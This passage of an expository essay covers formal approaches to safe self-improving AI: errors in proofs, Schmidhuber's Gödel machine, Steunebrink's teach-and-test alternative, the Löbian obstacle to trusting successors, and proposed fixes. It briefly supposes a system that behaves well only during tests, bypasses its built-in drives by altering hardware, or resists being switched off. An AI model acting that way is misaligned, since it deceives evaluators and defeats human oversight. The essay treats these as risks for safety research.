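That evidence can be strong for H, because engineers can test hardware thoroughly. It is much weaker for W if F concerns what happens in the world, because W must then predict how people and institutions will respond to a system more capable than the people who wrote W. Designers can use a smaller W if they choose an F about how the system makes decisions, as with Deep Blue's search for winning positions, but they then need another reason to believe that a system that decides in the right way will have good effects.

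### Mistakes in the proof and the specification

The proof may also be wrong. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a new type of digital signature with a proof of its security. Two years later, another group showed that it was easy to break, and the cause was an error in a four-page proof, according to MIRI.

Nobody has good figures on how common such errors are. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* collects anecdotes suggesting that published proofs are often wrong, though the theorems are usually true. For example, Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting the papers of the great mathematician David Hilbert for a collected edition. She was able to repair all but one without major changes to the theorems.

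This is only mildly reassuring for a safety proof. Mathematicians seem to have good instincts about which statements are true, and they mostly try to prove those. Nobody has comparable experience with the distant successors of a new kind of AI.

Even a small chance of error matters when the stakes are high. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the calculation is sound. Suppose a proof puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the proof is flawed, and the risk is 10% if it is. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000. Making the one-in-a-billion figure a thousand times smaller would barely change the overall risk, but halving the chance of a flaw would nearly halve it.

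Mechanical checking is the obvious way to reduce the chance of a flaw. In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, Kornai (2014) derived tolerable limits on the risk from advanced AI from ordinary safety engineering, and argued that mathematical proof is the only available tool that can keep the risk within them. He also called for automated theorem proving, so that several people can reasonably check the result.

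Mechanical checking cannot show that F is the right property. MIRI expected specifications of friendliness to be harder to get right than specifications of security because they involve a lot of philosophy. People can reject a proposed definition when they notice a flaw. But, as Arbital describes for coherent extrapolated volition, a team that rejected a dozen definitions in turn would probably end up accepting the first one whose flaws were hidden, rather than one without flaws.

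## The Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only on a proof

Designers who want a theorem about every successor have to prove it before any successor exists. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) has the machine do the proving instead. The machine, a theoretical design, can rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that searches for improvements, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 constructed formal statements about their own provability.

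### The parts of the machine

Two programs share the computer. The problem solver does the useful work, such as controlling a robot, and can start out as any existing method. The proof searcher looks for rewrites and for proofs that they help. The machine has a single life of T clock cycles. At any time t, its utility is the reward it can expect from then until the end:

```
u = expected value of  r(t) + r(t+1) + ... + r(T)
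```

Here r(t) is the reward received at cycle t. Designers can choose another utility function, such as the reward in the worst case, as long as they can state it formally.

A toy version could use the summing program again. Suppose the machine runs for 1,000,000 cycles, alternating between the solver and the searcher. The task is to sum the whole numbers from 1 to 100, over and over, and the environment gives one point per correct answer. The loop takes 300 solver cycles per answer, or 600 machine cycles. The environment accepts at most one answer every 20 cycles.

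The searcher starts with axioms that cover everything it needs for a proof.

| Axioms | What they describe | Example in the toy machine |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the memory, and how long it takes | A multiplication takes 2 cycles |
| Environment | How inputs depend on outputs, perhaps only as a range of probabilities | At most one answer every 20 cycles |
| Reward and utility | What events are worth, and the overall goal | One point per correct answer |
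| Initial software | The complete starting program | The loop and the searcher's own code |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, logic and probability | Rules for adding and multiplying |

The initial software contains a description of itself. This is not circular, because a program can include a routine that prints the whole program.

The searcher can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what it reads from the machine's memory. Schmidhuber allows the last because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it does. None of these steps can add an invalid line, so the machine needs no separate proof checker.

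### One rewrite, step by step

The searcher produces pairs, each made up of a program that would carry out a rewrite, which Schmidhuber calls switchprog, and a proof about that program. The machine acts when a proof ends in a target theorem, which has this form:

```
u(state at time t1, with switchbit = 1)  >  u(state at time t1, with switchbit = 0)
```

The switchbit is a single bit of memory. If it is 1, the machine runs switchprog. If it is 0, the machine keeps its current software and the searcher keeps searching.

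Suppose the searcher writes a switchprog that replaces the loop with the formula n(n+1)/2 and changes nothing else. Installing the formula takes 20 cycles, and each answer then needs only 10 of the solver's cycles. The searcher tries to prove the target theorem for cycle 400,000, when the machine will have 600,000 cycles left. It can do so in three steps:

1. The formula gives the same answer as the loop. The largest number it uses is 100 × 101 = 10,100, which fits easily in the machine's memory.
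2. With the rewrite, the machine answers once every 20 cycles for the remaining 599,980 cycles and earns 29,999 points.
3. Without it, the machine earns at most 29,517 points. Suppose the searcher's code implies that finding any other proof would take at least 10,000 more cycles. The loop earns about 17 points in that time, and no software can earn more than 29,500 in the 590,000 cycles after that.

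The machine then checks that cycle 400,000 has not passed, sets the switchbit to 1, waits for the right moment and runs switchprog. If the proof had taken too long, the searcher would have had to find a new proof for a later time.

The toy proof calculates points, but Schmidhuber notes that the machine only has to prove which utility is higher. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's routines is worth the moment it takes, without calculating the machine's utility in either case.

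### The optimality theorem

Schmidhuber's main theorem can be put as follows:

```
If    the utility function u can be expressed formally,
and   the axiom system is consistent,
and   the machine runs a switchprog after proving its target theorem,
then  running that switchprog now has higher utility than
      waiting for the searcher to produce a different one.
```

The proof depends on what happens if the switchbit stays at 0. The machine would go on searching, so the utility of that option already includes any better rewrite it would find later. The formula therefore had to beat 29,517 points, even though running the loop until the end of the machine's life would earn only 1,000.

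The comparison can also rule out a rewrite that is much better than the current program. Suppose the searcher first generates a switchprog that takes 200,000 cycles to install the formula and answers nothing in the meantime. It would earn 20,000 points, 20 times as many as keeping the loop. But if the searcher would find the 20-cycle version after another 10,000 cycles, waiting would earn about 29,516 points. The target theorem for the slow version is therefore false, and a sound proof system cannot prove it.

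The same comparison covers damage to the searcher itself. A rewrite that made later improvements harder to find would lower the machine's future utility, so a proof that the rewrite is worthwhile must account for that loss. Schmidhuber therefore needs no separate program to supervise changes to the searcher.

He calls such rewrites "globally optimal", meaning only that they are optimal compared with what the present searcher would go on to find. A different searcher might have found something better. The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will ever improve, because a machine that never finds a proof and runs the loop for its whole lifetime still satisfies it.

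### What the proofs leave open

If the axioms are true, each rewrite raises expected utility. But the theorem assumes only that they are consistent, meaning they never lead to a contradiction, and consistent axioms can be false. Suppose an axiom states that a multiplication takes 2 cycles when it really takes 1,000. The machine could then prove that the formula is faster than the loop and replace the loop with it, even though the formula is more than three times slower.

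Discovering the error by timing a multiplication could make things worse, because the observation would contradict the axiom. In standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the machine could prove the target theorem for any rewrite. Schmidhuber suggests describing error-prone hardware with probabilities. This avoids some of these contradictions, because an unlikely event does not contradict a prediction that it is unlikely, but it also makes the machine's theorems only probably true.

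Even if the axioms are true, the guarantee covers only expected utility, so a rewrite might still lead a robot to run an experiment that was worth trying but turns out badly.

The design also does nothing to make the utility function good for people. Like the realistic agents of Everitt and colleagues, the machine evaluates any change to this function by the current one, so it keeps a bad goal as firmly as a good one. In one of Schmidhuber's examples of a useful self-improvement, a machine with a 100-year life spends 10 years building faster hardware from the physical resources around it. If the utility function gives no weight to people's need for those resources, the proof that the change is useful won't account for that need either.

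The requirement for proof is not permanent either. Schmidhuber expects the machine will usually keep some form of proof search, but it may delete the searcher if it can prove that this is worthwhile. This could happen where repeating one simple action as fast as possible earns the most reward.

### Why the proofs are hard to find

Schmidhuber's initial searcher runs many short proof-writing programs and gives each one a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with its length. If there are 10 possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets a share of 1 in 10^20. If that program needs 1,000 steps to write the proof, a computer that performs a billion steps per second could take about three million years to finish it. Schmidhuber says this search has an "optimal order of complexity" because the slowdown factor does not grow as the problems get harder, but a constant factor can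 still be far too large to be practical.

Schmidhuber hoped that the machine would find ways to speed up its own proof searcher. It would have to find the first speedup with the original, slow searcher, and he ended the paper by asking which useful theorems designers should supply at the start. He also expected limited rewrites to be easier to justify than complete ones. In his example, a machine has an empty fridge at 8 p.m. and the shops close at 8.30. It may be able to prove that it should set off now before it has worked out the best route.

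Proving that a change will improve a system that learns is much harder. Suppose an AI proposes to train its neural network with a lower learning rate, which means adjusting the weights by smaller amounts at each step. A Gödel machine would need axioms precise enough to predict how this would affect everything the network later does. Formal reasoning can handle uncertainty, but Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that such axioms and proofs are hard to obtain in practice. They therefore accept statistical evidence instead of proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine, another recent system, relies on test results.

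Schmidhuber saw no reason to worry about the limits of proof, because if no proof exists that a rewrite is useful, "humans cannot do much either". But people can adopt an improvement without a proof. They can try a lower learning rate, for example, and keep it if it works, at the risk that it fails in a case they did not test.

Even with unlimited time, a system that accepts only proven improvements misses some real ones. A program can list every provable improvement by going through all possible texts in order of length and keeping the valid proofs, but no program can list every real improvement.

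To see why, count a rewrite as an improvement if it is faster and never gives a wrong answer. For any computer program P, consider a rewrite that installs the formula, runs P slowly in the background and starts giving wrong answers if P ever stops. This rewrite is an improvement exactly when P runs forever. If a program could list all the improvements and nothing else, another program could determine whether P stops by running P and watching the list, because eventually either P would stop or the rewrite would appear. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every P. A program can list the provable improvements, and a sound system proves only true ones, so some improvements have no proof.

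Schmidhuber replies to such objections that a real machine has a limited life and will encounter only a limited number of events. It could in principle check every case, but this might take longer than its whole life. He accepts that a realistic machine must also pass over any improvement it cannot prove with its available time and memory. Other kinds of automatic gate face a similar limit. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can be both sound and complete.

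### The attempt to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, worked with him on implementing the Gödel machine. In the interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013), he described Sleight, a platform on which a running program could inspect and change its own code and variables. On an average desktop computer, the program had about 50 million opportunities per second to do so. These changes could cripple the program but could not crash the platform.

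Sleight also dealt with an old difficulty in designing such systems. If a program can inspect its interpreter (the program that runs it), that interpreter seems to need another one above it, and so on without end. Sleight used a single interpreter and kept a stack of its saved states, which had the same effect as an endless series of interpreters.

This gave Steunebrink a machine that could rewrite itself at almost any moment, but it could not yet prove that it should. He was still encoding the rules by which Sleight ran programs, so that a program on Sleight could reason about them. He also did not know how well existing theorem provers would work, because they are normally designed to reason about something that doesn't change while they run. Here, the prover would have to reason about running code that included itself. Löb's theorem, the source of the Löbian obstacle, was another possible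 problem. Nobody has yet built a full Gödel machine.

### Teaching a system as it grows

Steunebrink already doubted in 2013 that anyone would program an ultimate algorithm, run it and sit back. He thought people might have to raise an AI more like a child, with lessons, tests and corrections, and he worked on both approaches in case one failed.

He later set out three objections to proof in the Future of Life Institute's project summary *Experience-based AI (EXPAI)*. First, proofs depend on idealised assumptions, which are inaccurate and incomplete descriptions of the world and of the constraints people want to impose. Second, systems that rely on proof progressively lose trust in their successors because of Löb's theorem. Third, finding a substantial change that is provably beneficial takes either "tremendous foresight or intractable search".

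In *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016) also argued that people are not wise enough to design a flawlessly benevolent AI, so a machine might perfectly optimise itself towards a flawed utility function. Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, so this is partly a criticism of his own work.

Their alternative is a system that makes very small changes without first proving anything about them. Each change adds something instead of overwriting what was there. The system tries it, rates it over time and can undo it. In the toy machine, the formula would run alongside the loop and gradually take over if its answers kept earning points. Steunebrink (2017), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, called this a backward-looking "proof". He also rejected a draft principle requiring any self-modifying AI to keep the safety of the whole new system verifiable.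 He considered it more important that the AI understand how a chain of actions can lead it to violate its ethical constraints.

This shifts much of the responsibility from programmers to teachers. Interviewed in *How Can AI Learn to Be Safe?* (Davey, 2016), Steunebrink described work on what to teach such a system, in what order, and how to test whether it had understood. Depending on the results, the teachers would continue, repeat the lesson or start over. A system called AERA was a proof of concept for the architecture, but the methods for teaching and testing ethical values still needed a lot of work.

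The approach avoids the search for proofs and can correct many ordinary mistakes, but its evidence comes only from situations that have already arisen. Like other forms of testing, it could therefore miss a formula that fails only for odd numbers or a system that behaves well only during tests.

This approach also doesn't remove the need to get things right in advance. Steunebrink argued that an AI's values have to become stable before it can stop people from switching it off, by force or persuasion. The teachers would therefore have to judge from tests alone whether they had finished in time. The 2016 paper concedes that careful programming cannot prevent a sophisticated system from bypassing its built-in drives, for example by altering its own hardware. The tests are supposed to show whether the system understands those drives and has come to value them.

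In later work, Steunebrink again called for machines that can reason about their own properties. Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) outlined Holon, a system meant to work out the properties of a whole from those of its parts. They argued that such a system must be able to determine whether a desired property can be preserved, and saw obvious implications for safety.

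## Why a system cannot simply prove its successor trustworthy

Steunebrink's second objection to proof, that systems relying on it progressively lose trust in their successors, comes from a theorem of mathematical logic. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what the theorem means for self-improving AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They studied an agent that acts only on proofs and found that, on the most natural line of reasoning, it cannot approve a successor that works the same way, even an exact copy. They were looking for a design that "tiles", meaning that an agent with that design would choose to pass it on unchanged, as one tile repeats across a floor.

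### An agent that acts only on proofs

Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant by choosing from a fixed list of plans. It relies on a theory T, which is a set of axioms with rules of inference, and it follows one rule:

```
Carry out plan p only if T proves "p is safe".
```

T includes ordinary arithmetic, which is enough to describe computer programs. T can therefore also describe its own proofs, because a proof is a text that a program can check.

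One of the plans is to hand the plant over to a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same T. This plan is safe if everything the successor does is safe, and the agent could try to prove that in three steps:

1. The successor will carry out a plan only if T proves that the plan is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So every plan that the successor carries out is safe.

The agent can establish the first step by reading the successor's code. The second step requires T to prove, for each plan p, "if T proves that p is safe, then p is safe". To reason this way about any subject, the agent needs T to prove "if T proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. Logicians call this a reflection principle.

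*Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* (Halbach, 2026) shows in a few lines that a theory that proves its own soundness in this way is inconsistent. The principle looks harmless because anyone who relies on T already accepts whatever it proves. Philosophers of logic discuss the idea that accepting a theory implicitly commits a person to its soundness.

### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb proved a more exact result in 1955:

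```
If    T proves "if T proves φ, then φ",
then  T proves φ.
```

T proves "if T proves 2 + 2 = 4, then 2 + 2 = 4", but it also proves 2 + 2 = 4 itself, so the conditional doesn't help anyone who doubts the sum. If T cannot prove a statement φ, it also cannot prove that φ would be true if T proved it.

The argument uses a sentence that refers to itself. By a trick like the one that lets the Gödel machine's software contain its own description, there is a sentence L that T proves equivalent to the following:

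```
L:  if T proves L, then φ
```

Now assume that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Arithmetic is strong enough for T to carry out this reasoning about its own proofs:

1. Suppose T proves L.
2. Then T also proves "if T proves L, then φ", because T proves that this is equivalent to L.
3. T also proves "T proves L", because it can check the proof of L line by line.
4. Combining the last two, T proves φ.
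5. By the assumption, φ is therefore true.

These steps prove "if T proves L, then φ" in T. That sentence is equivalent to L, so T proves L. By checking this proof, T also proves "T proves L". Together with "if T proves L, then φ", this gives a proof of φ in T.

If φ is "0 = 1", the sentence "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to the claim that T is consistent. A theory that proved this would also prove 0 = 1, so no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If T proved the reflection principle for every φ, it would prove every sentence, true or false.

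In the chemical plant, suppose one plan on the list is to open a valve that floods the building, and T proves that this plan is unsafe. If T is consistent, it does not also prove that the plan is safe, so the successor will never open the valve. But the agent cannot prove this. It would have to prove that T never proves the plan safe, which would show that T is consistent, and T cannot prove its own consistency. The agent therefore cannot rule out that its successor will carry out a plan the agent has proved unsafe.

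If the successor can search only proofs up to a certain length, the agent could in principle check them all and confirm that none proves the valve plan safe. But the agent would then have done the search it wanted a faster successor to do.

A designer can't solve the problem by adding an axiom that whatever the system proves, including with the help of this axiom, is true. The enlarged theory proves everything, including that every successor is safe, so the agent's gate can accept any successor. This is much worse than rejecting good successors, as the gate does without the axiom.

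### A chain of weaker theories

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory than its own. Let T0 be ordinary arithmetic. T1 is T0 plus, for every sentence φ, the axiom "if T0 proves φ, then φ". T2 adds the corresponding axioms about T1. Löb's theorem does not make these theories inconsistent, because each theory's new axioms are only about proofs in the theory below it.

Suppose agent A2 uses theory T2 and is deciding whether to build A1, which uses theory T1. A2 can prove from A1's code that A1 will carry out a plan only if T1 proves the plan safe. For each plan, T2 has an axiom stating that the plan is safe if T1 proves it safe. A2 can therefore prove that A1 will act safely, so it builds A1.

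A1 may later want to build A0, which uses T0. A2 did not have to consider A0 separately, because building it is one more plan that A1 will carry out only if T1 proves it safe. A1 can find such a proof using its axioms about T0. The chain stops at A0, which has no axioms about the reliability of T0 and so cannot approve even a copy of itself.

| Agent | Proves that T0 is consistent | Proves that T1 is consistent | Successors it can approve by this method |
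|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | Yes | Yes | Those that use T1 or T0 |
| A1 | Yes | No | Those that use T0 |
| A0 | No | No | None that use T0 |

Each agent can also prove less than the one before. Suppose engineers connect the valve to a program that searches for a contradiction in T1 and opens the valve only if it finds one. A2 can prove that this arrangement is safe, but A1 cannot. Few real decisions depend on facts like this, so A0 might run the plant just as well as A2 did.

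The limit on the number of successors is more serious. An agent that starts with T2 can have only two successors, so the million changes that Yudkowsky and colleagues imagined would require it to start with T1,000,000. Combining T0, T1, T2 and so on into one theory would let the first agent choose a chain of any length. But its first successor would have to use a particular theory from the list, such as T500, and at most 500 more could follow. Each version would have to use a weaker theory than the last, although self-improvement is supposed to make it a better reasoner.

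The need for extra assumptions also arises in working software. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) built a reflection principle for HOL, a logic that several theorem-proving programs use. They described HOL inside HOL, so that the outer copy could use the inner copy's proofs. HOL cannot prove itself consistent, so they had to assume that a "large enough" type (a collection of objects) exists. They tried to make this equivalent to a well-known assumption in set theory, that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite number so large that the standard axioms cannot prove it exists. The method worked because the outer HOL had stronger assumptions than the inner one, just as T1 has stronger assumptions than T0.

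### Trusting decisions that nobody can foresee

The agent has to trust a smarter successor for general reasons, such as how the successor makes decisions, without knowing what those decisions will be. If the agent could work out every plan the successor would choose and prove each one safe, it would not need a reflection principle, but the successor would be no smarter than the agent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds more capable than their own.

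*Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) also named this kind of reasoning after Vinge. For example, a chess player who decides to think for another minute cannot know what the extra thought will produce, because if they did, they would not need to think. But the player does expect to spend the minute trying to win rather than lose, as LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* points out, and that is enough to make the minute worthwhile.

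The usual mathematics of rational choice leaves out the problem of trusting a smarter successor. Backward induction, for example, starts with the last decision in a sequence and works back to the first, choosing the best option at each step. To use it on a smarter successor, the agent would have to check what the successor would do in every situation. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) compares a military drone with an artificial general in command of a whole war. Engineers could use existing methods to verify that the drone obeys its rules of engagement. The general would be much harder to verify, because it would invent strategies that nobody had considered.

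Proof-based agents are useful for studying this because a proof can cover every decision of a certain kind without listing each one, as the summing program's proof did for every n. An agent can easily prove general facts about how its successor searches for proofs, but Löb's theorem prevents it from concluding from them that what the successor proves is true.

### Whether the obstacle matters for real systems

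No AI system in use today chooses its actions by proving theorems about them. The self-improving prototypes that Pu and colleagues survey keep or discard changes based on evaluations. A natural objection is therefore that the Löbian obstacle arises only because the model is unrealistic.

According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They used proofs because they knew of no better formal model of abstract reasoning, and they hoped the results would help with more realistic models. Soares and Fallenstein also suggested that a system might reason informally most of the time but demand something close to formal verification before its riskiest changes to itself, as engineers do for autopilot software. Such a system would still face the obstacle to proving its successor trustworthy when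 it considered those changes.

They also argued that many of the same difficulties appear in early attempts to combine logic with probability. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when the agent gives it a probability below one half. If the agent knows its probability for the sentence is below one half, it knows the sentence is true and should give it a probability of 1. If it knows its probability is one half or more, it knows the sentence is false and should give it 0. Both cases contradict the probability the agent actually gives, so no agent can both know all its own probabilities exactly and keep them consistent.

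But this problem is different from the one Löb's theorem poses, which depends on proof. The researcher Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that is very confident in its successor's conclusions, without claiming to have proved them reliable, may avoid the obstacle. Armstrong did not show that such an agent would preserve its own design.

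Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, tried to show this for agents that maximise expected utility. In one of their theorems, the agent chooses all its present and future actions in a single calculation, so it has no later decisions to trust. Another theorem allows separate decisions, but in effect assumes that the agent already believes its own decisions are good. Demski and colleagues call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and try to replace it with more detailed ones. They describe all their results as mathematical sketches.

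The objection is correct that Löb's theorem does not prevent current AI systems from improving themselves. But that still leaves open the question the theorem raised, of when a reasoner is justified in trusting another that reasons the same way. People can't answer this question about themselves either, but they can check their conclusions against other people's and change slowly. An AI that replaces itself with something smarter may have to rely on its own judgement alone.

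Systems that use evaluations face a looser version of the problem. Pu and colleagues note that if a system revises the criteria by which it judges its own changes, a higher score may mean only that the score now measures something else. Löb's theorem is not involved here, and an independent evaluator may be able to detect the change. But if the system also uses the new criteria to approve further revisions, something other than those criteria has to justify adopting them.

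### What the obstacle does not rule out

Löb's theorem limits what an agent can prove using T but doesn't affect how its successor behaves. If T is sound, a successor that acts only on T's proofs will be just as safe as the original, whether or not anyone can prove this in T. Designers who are already willing to rely on T can therefore approve the successor themselves by assuming that T is sound, just as every user of a proof checker assumes that its logic is sound.

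Many changes do not raise this problem. When the summing program replaced its loop with a formula, the gate did not have to trust the formula's reasoning, because a formula does not reason. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), argues that if every change a program makes to itself must come with a proof, people can prove properties of the whole system even as it changes. She suggests this could lead to new ways of organising self-improving systems.

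The obstacle appears when a change affects the part of the system that will judge later changes, and the system has to approve that part based on how the part reasons. Even then, the theorem rules out only one kind of justification. Researchers have proposed several ways for an agent to trust an equally strong successor without proving that everything its own theory proves is true.

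## Formal ways for one version to trust the next

The agent in the chemical plant got stuck because it had to prove that everything its theory T proves is true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) also look for designs that require proving less. One is the chain of weaker theories, which allows only a fixed number of successors. Another, called parametric polymorphism, lets every successor use the same theory as the first agent.

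### Safe for an unknown number of steps

The idea came from Benja Fallenstein of MIRI. In programming, parametric polymorphism describes code that works for any type of data. Here, T gets a new symbol, κ (kappa), which stands for some whole number, but no axiom states which one. For every statement φ(κ), T also has this axiom:

```
If κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).
```

The agent can therefore trust T's theorems about κ once it has lowered κ by one. Its rule for choosing plans mentions κ too:

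```
Carry out plan p only if T proves "p does no harm in the next κ steps".
```

Suppose the agent wants to hand the plant to a successor that follows the same rule with the same T, and the handover takes one harmless step. The agent needs a proof that handing over does no harm in the next κ steps. If κ is 0, there are no steps in which harm could happen. If κ is more than 0, the handover takes one of the κ steps. The successor then carries out a plan only if T proves that the plan does no harm for κ steps, and by the axiom the plan really does no harm for at least κ − 1 steps. Together with the handover, that makes at least κ harmless steps, so the agent can approve the handover. The successor can approve the next one in the same way, however long the chain.

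An outsider can check that the new axioms are true. If κ is 0, they add nothing, so T is ordinary arithmetic and its theorems are true. If κ is 1, they mean that T's theorems are true when κ is read as 0, which was just shown. The same argument leads from 1 to 2, and so on. A plan that T proves harmless for κ steps is therefore harmless for any number of steps. The agent cannot make this argument for every κ at once, because it would then have proved T sound.

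The method suits goals that can only fail at some particular step, such as never flooding the building. It lets successors become faster and better at finding proofs, but they can't add axioms to T, because T can't prove that the new axioms are true. Like the original agent, each successor still has to prove every plan harmless before it acts.

Fallenstein and Kumar's reflection principle for HOL was partly a step towards building such an agent. Their program starts with a model of HOL inside HOL, a collection of objects that satisfies HOL's axioms. Anything the inner HOL proves is true in that model. For each statement φ, the program proves that φ means the same inside the model as outside, so if the inner HOL proves φ, then φ holds. It needs a new proof for every φ because HOL cannot define truth for all of its own statements.

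A single model supports only one round of trust. To cover a series of successors, Fallenstein and Kumar assumed an infinite hierarchy of ever larger models and required the agent to prove its actions safe without knowing which level it is on. They called this approach model polymorphism because the unknown model replaces the unknown number κ.

Kumar's team later tried to apply it to a toy agent in Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots can inspect and rebuild one another. They wanted a HOL prover to check a theorem about an agent reasoning about itself over several rounds. Creighton reported in 2019 that this turned out to be a massive undertaking. The team built much of the infrastructure and learned more about what the theorem and a prototype would require, but finished neither.

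### The procrastination paradox

Some goals cannot fail at any particular step. Suppose an agent has to make sure that somebody presses a button at least once, and it does not matter when. At every step, the agent can press the button or leave the task to a successor, provided that it can prove that the button will eventually be pressed. Yudkowsky described in a short note of 2013 what happens if such an agent fully trusts its own theory. It reasons as follows:

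1. My successor will either press the button or leave the task to its own successor.
2. If it presses the button, the goal is met.
3. If it leaves the task to another, it must first have proved that someone will press the button. Whatever it proves is true, so the goal is met.
4. Either way, someone will press the button, so I don't have to.

Every successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Each agent had a proof that someone would, so their theory proved a falsehood. For a theory that proves its own soundness, this follows from Löb's theorem. But the paradox also arises in some systems that avoid an outright contradiction, which makes it a useful test for new proposals.

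Parametric polymorphism passes the test. The agent would need a proof that someone presses the button within κ steps, and the proof must hold even if κ is 0, so the agent would have to press the button now. This prevents procrastination, but it also stops the agent from leaving the task to a better-placed successor unless the designers set a deadline. The goal then becomes "the deadline never passes with the button unpressed", which can only fail at a particular step.

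### Settling for the existence of a proof

The mathematician Nik Weaver proposed a different approach in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013). He added a predicate to arithmetic, "is assertible", which is meant to apply to statements that a reasoner is entitled to assert. The enlarged system can prove that all its theorems are assertible. It has no axiom stating that whatever is assertible is true, because with that axiom it could prove that all its theorems are true, and Löb's theorem would apply.

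An agent that asks only whether a plan's safety is assertible can therefore accept a successor that acts on the system's proofs. But if the system is consistent, it cannot prove that "0 = 1" is not assertible. Such a proof would imply that the system never proves 0 = 1 and is therefore consistent, and by Gödel's theorem a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. As far as the agent can prove, then, every statement might be assertible, including that flooding the building is safe. People who believe the axioms have good reason to think otherwise, but their reason comes from outside the system.

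Theories not designed for self-improving AI have a similar problem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy, become inconsistent once they include sentences about themselves. It offers two replacements that avoid this. But consistency alone does not let an agent build a successor, since an agent that trusted no successor could also be consistent.

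Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, gets an agent to accept a copy of itself by changing what the agent has to prove. In his puzzle, people either offer a program chocolate or show it the code of another program and ask whether it accepts that program as its successor. The program should accept many successors, but every program in every chain of successors has to accept the chocolate.

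A program is "good" if every chain of successors that starts with it always accepts the chocolate. An obvious design accepts only programs that T proves good. This runs into the Löbian obstacle, because to prove itself good, the program would have to prove that every program T proves good really is good.

Payor's new definition is slightly different:

```
X is good if X accepts the chocolate,
and T proves that every successor X accepts is good.
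```

The new program accepts Y only if T proves that Y is good in this sense. It accepts the chocolate, and its code guarantees that T has proved every successor it accepts to be good. The program therefore meets the definition, and because T can prove this, the program accepts a copy of itself. It also accepts the earlier program and every successor that the earlier program accepted.

The program never proves that its distant successors will accept the chocolate, only that there will be a proof at each step. Someone who already believes that T is sound can go down the chain and conclude that what each proof shows is true. As with Weaver's system, this last step relies on people's trust in T. Payor says that the idea was proposed at least 13 years earlier, and he calls the result brittle. For example, his program rejects any program that accepts a successor after proving only that a proof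 of the successor's goodness exists, although this would be just as reliable if T is sound.

The trick also fails when the goal is to press a button eventually. Suppose a program counts as good if it presses the button now or leaves the task to a successor that T proves good. A program that always leaves the task to a copy of itself will never press the button, but T still proves it good. By the definition, if T proves this program good, then it is good. T can prove that conditional, so by Löb's theorem T proves that the program is good. Proving that a successor is provably good is therefore enough for goals like always accepting chocolate, but not for goals that must eventually be achieved.

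A reader of Payor's post suggested accepting a successor if it is very probably safe, with the chance of failure shrinking each generation so that the total risk stays small. Payor replied that people would then need a reason to trust the probabilities. The best answer he knew of was logical induction, which grew out of an earlier attempt to let a system assign probabilities to statements about itself.

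### Probabilities that refer to themselves

In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues considered a system that gives each sentence φ a probability P(φ), including sentences about P itself. They wanted it to know its own probabilities. Knowing them exactly is impossible, because of the sentence that is true exactly when the system gives it a probability below one half. So they asked for slightly less. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

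```
If    a < P(φ) < b,
then  P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.
```

If the probability that the system assigns to a sentence lies strictly between a and b, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. The system can determine its own probabilities to any number of decimal places, but never exactly.

The troublesome sentence, G, states that P(G) is less than one half. If P(G) were 0.4, the system would be certain that P(G) is between 0.3 and 0.5, and so that G is true, which would make P(G) 1 instead. Values above one half lead to a similar contradiction, so P(G) must be exactly one half. The system is then certain that P(G) lies within any range around one half, such as 0.49 to 0.51, however narrow, but uncertain whether P(G) is just below one half. It gives each possibility equal weight, which is why P(G) is one half.

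Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues proved that a consistent P of this kind exists. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called this a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem that no consistent language rich enough for arithmetic can define its own truth. Probability 1 can replace truth for many purposes, and the small loss of precision avoids the contradiction.

But the result only shows that P exists. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that some assignment of probabilities matches its own description of itself but gives no way to find one. Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), which announced the result, acknowledged this, and no computer program can calculate such a P. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) described a further problem with both P and a closely related tool called a reflective oracle. Both let an agent look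 ahead to the output of any computation, including its own, so neither shows how to trust a successor that is too clever to predict.

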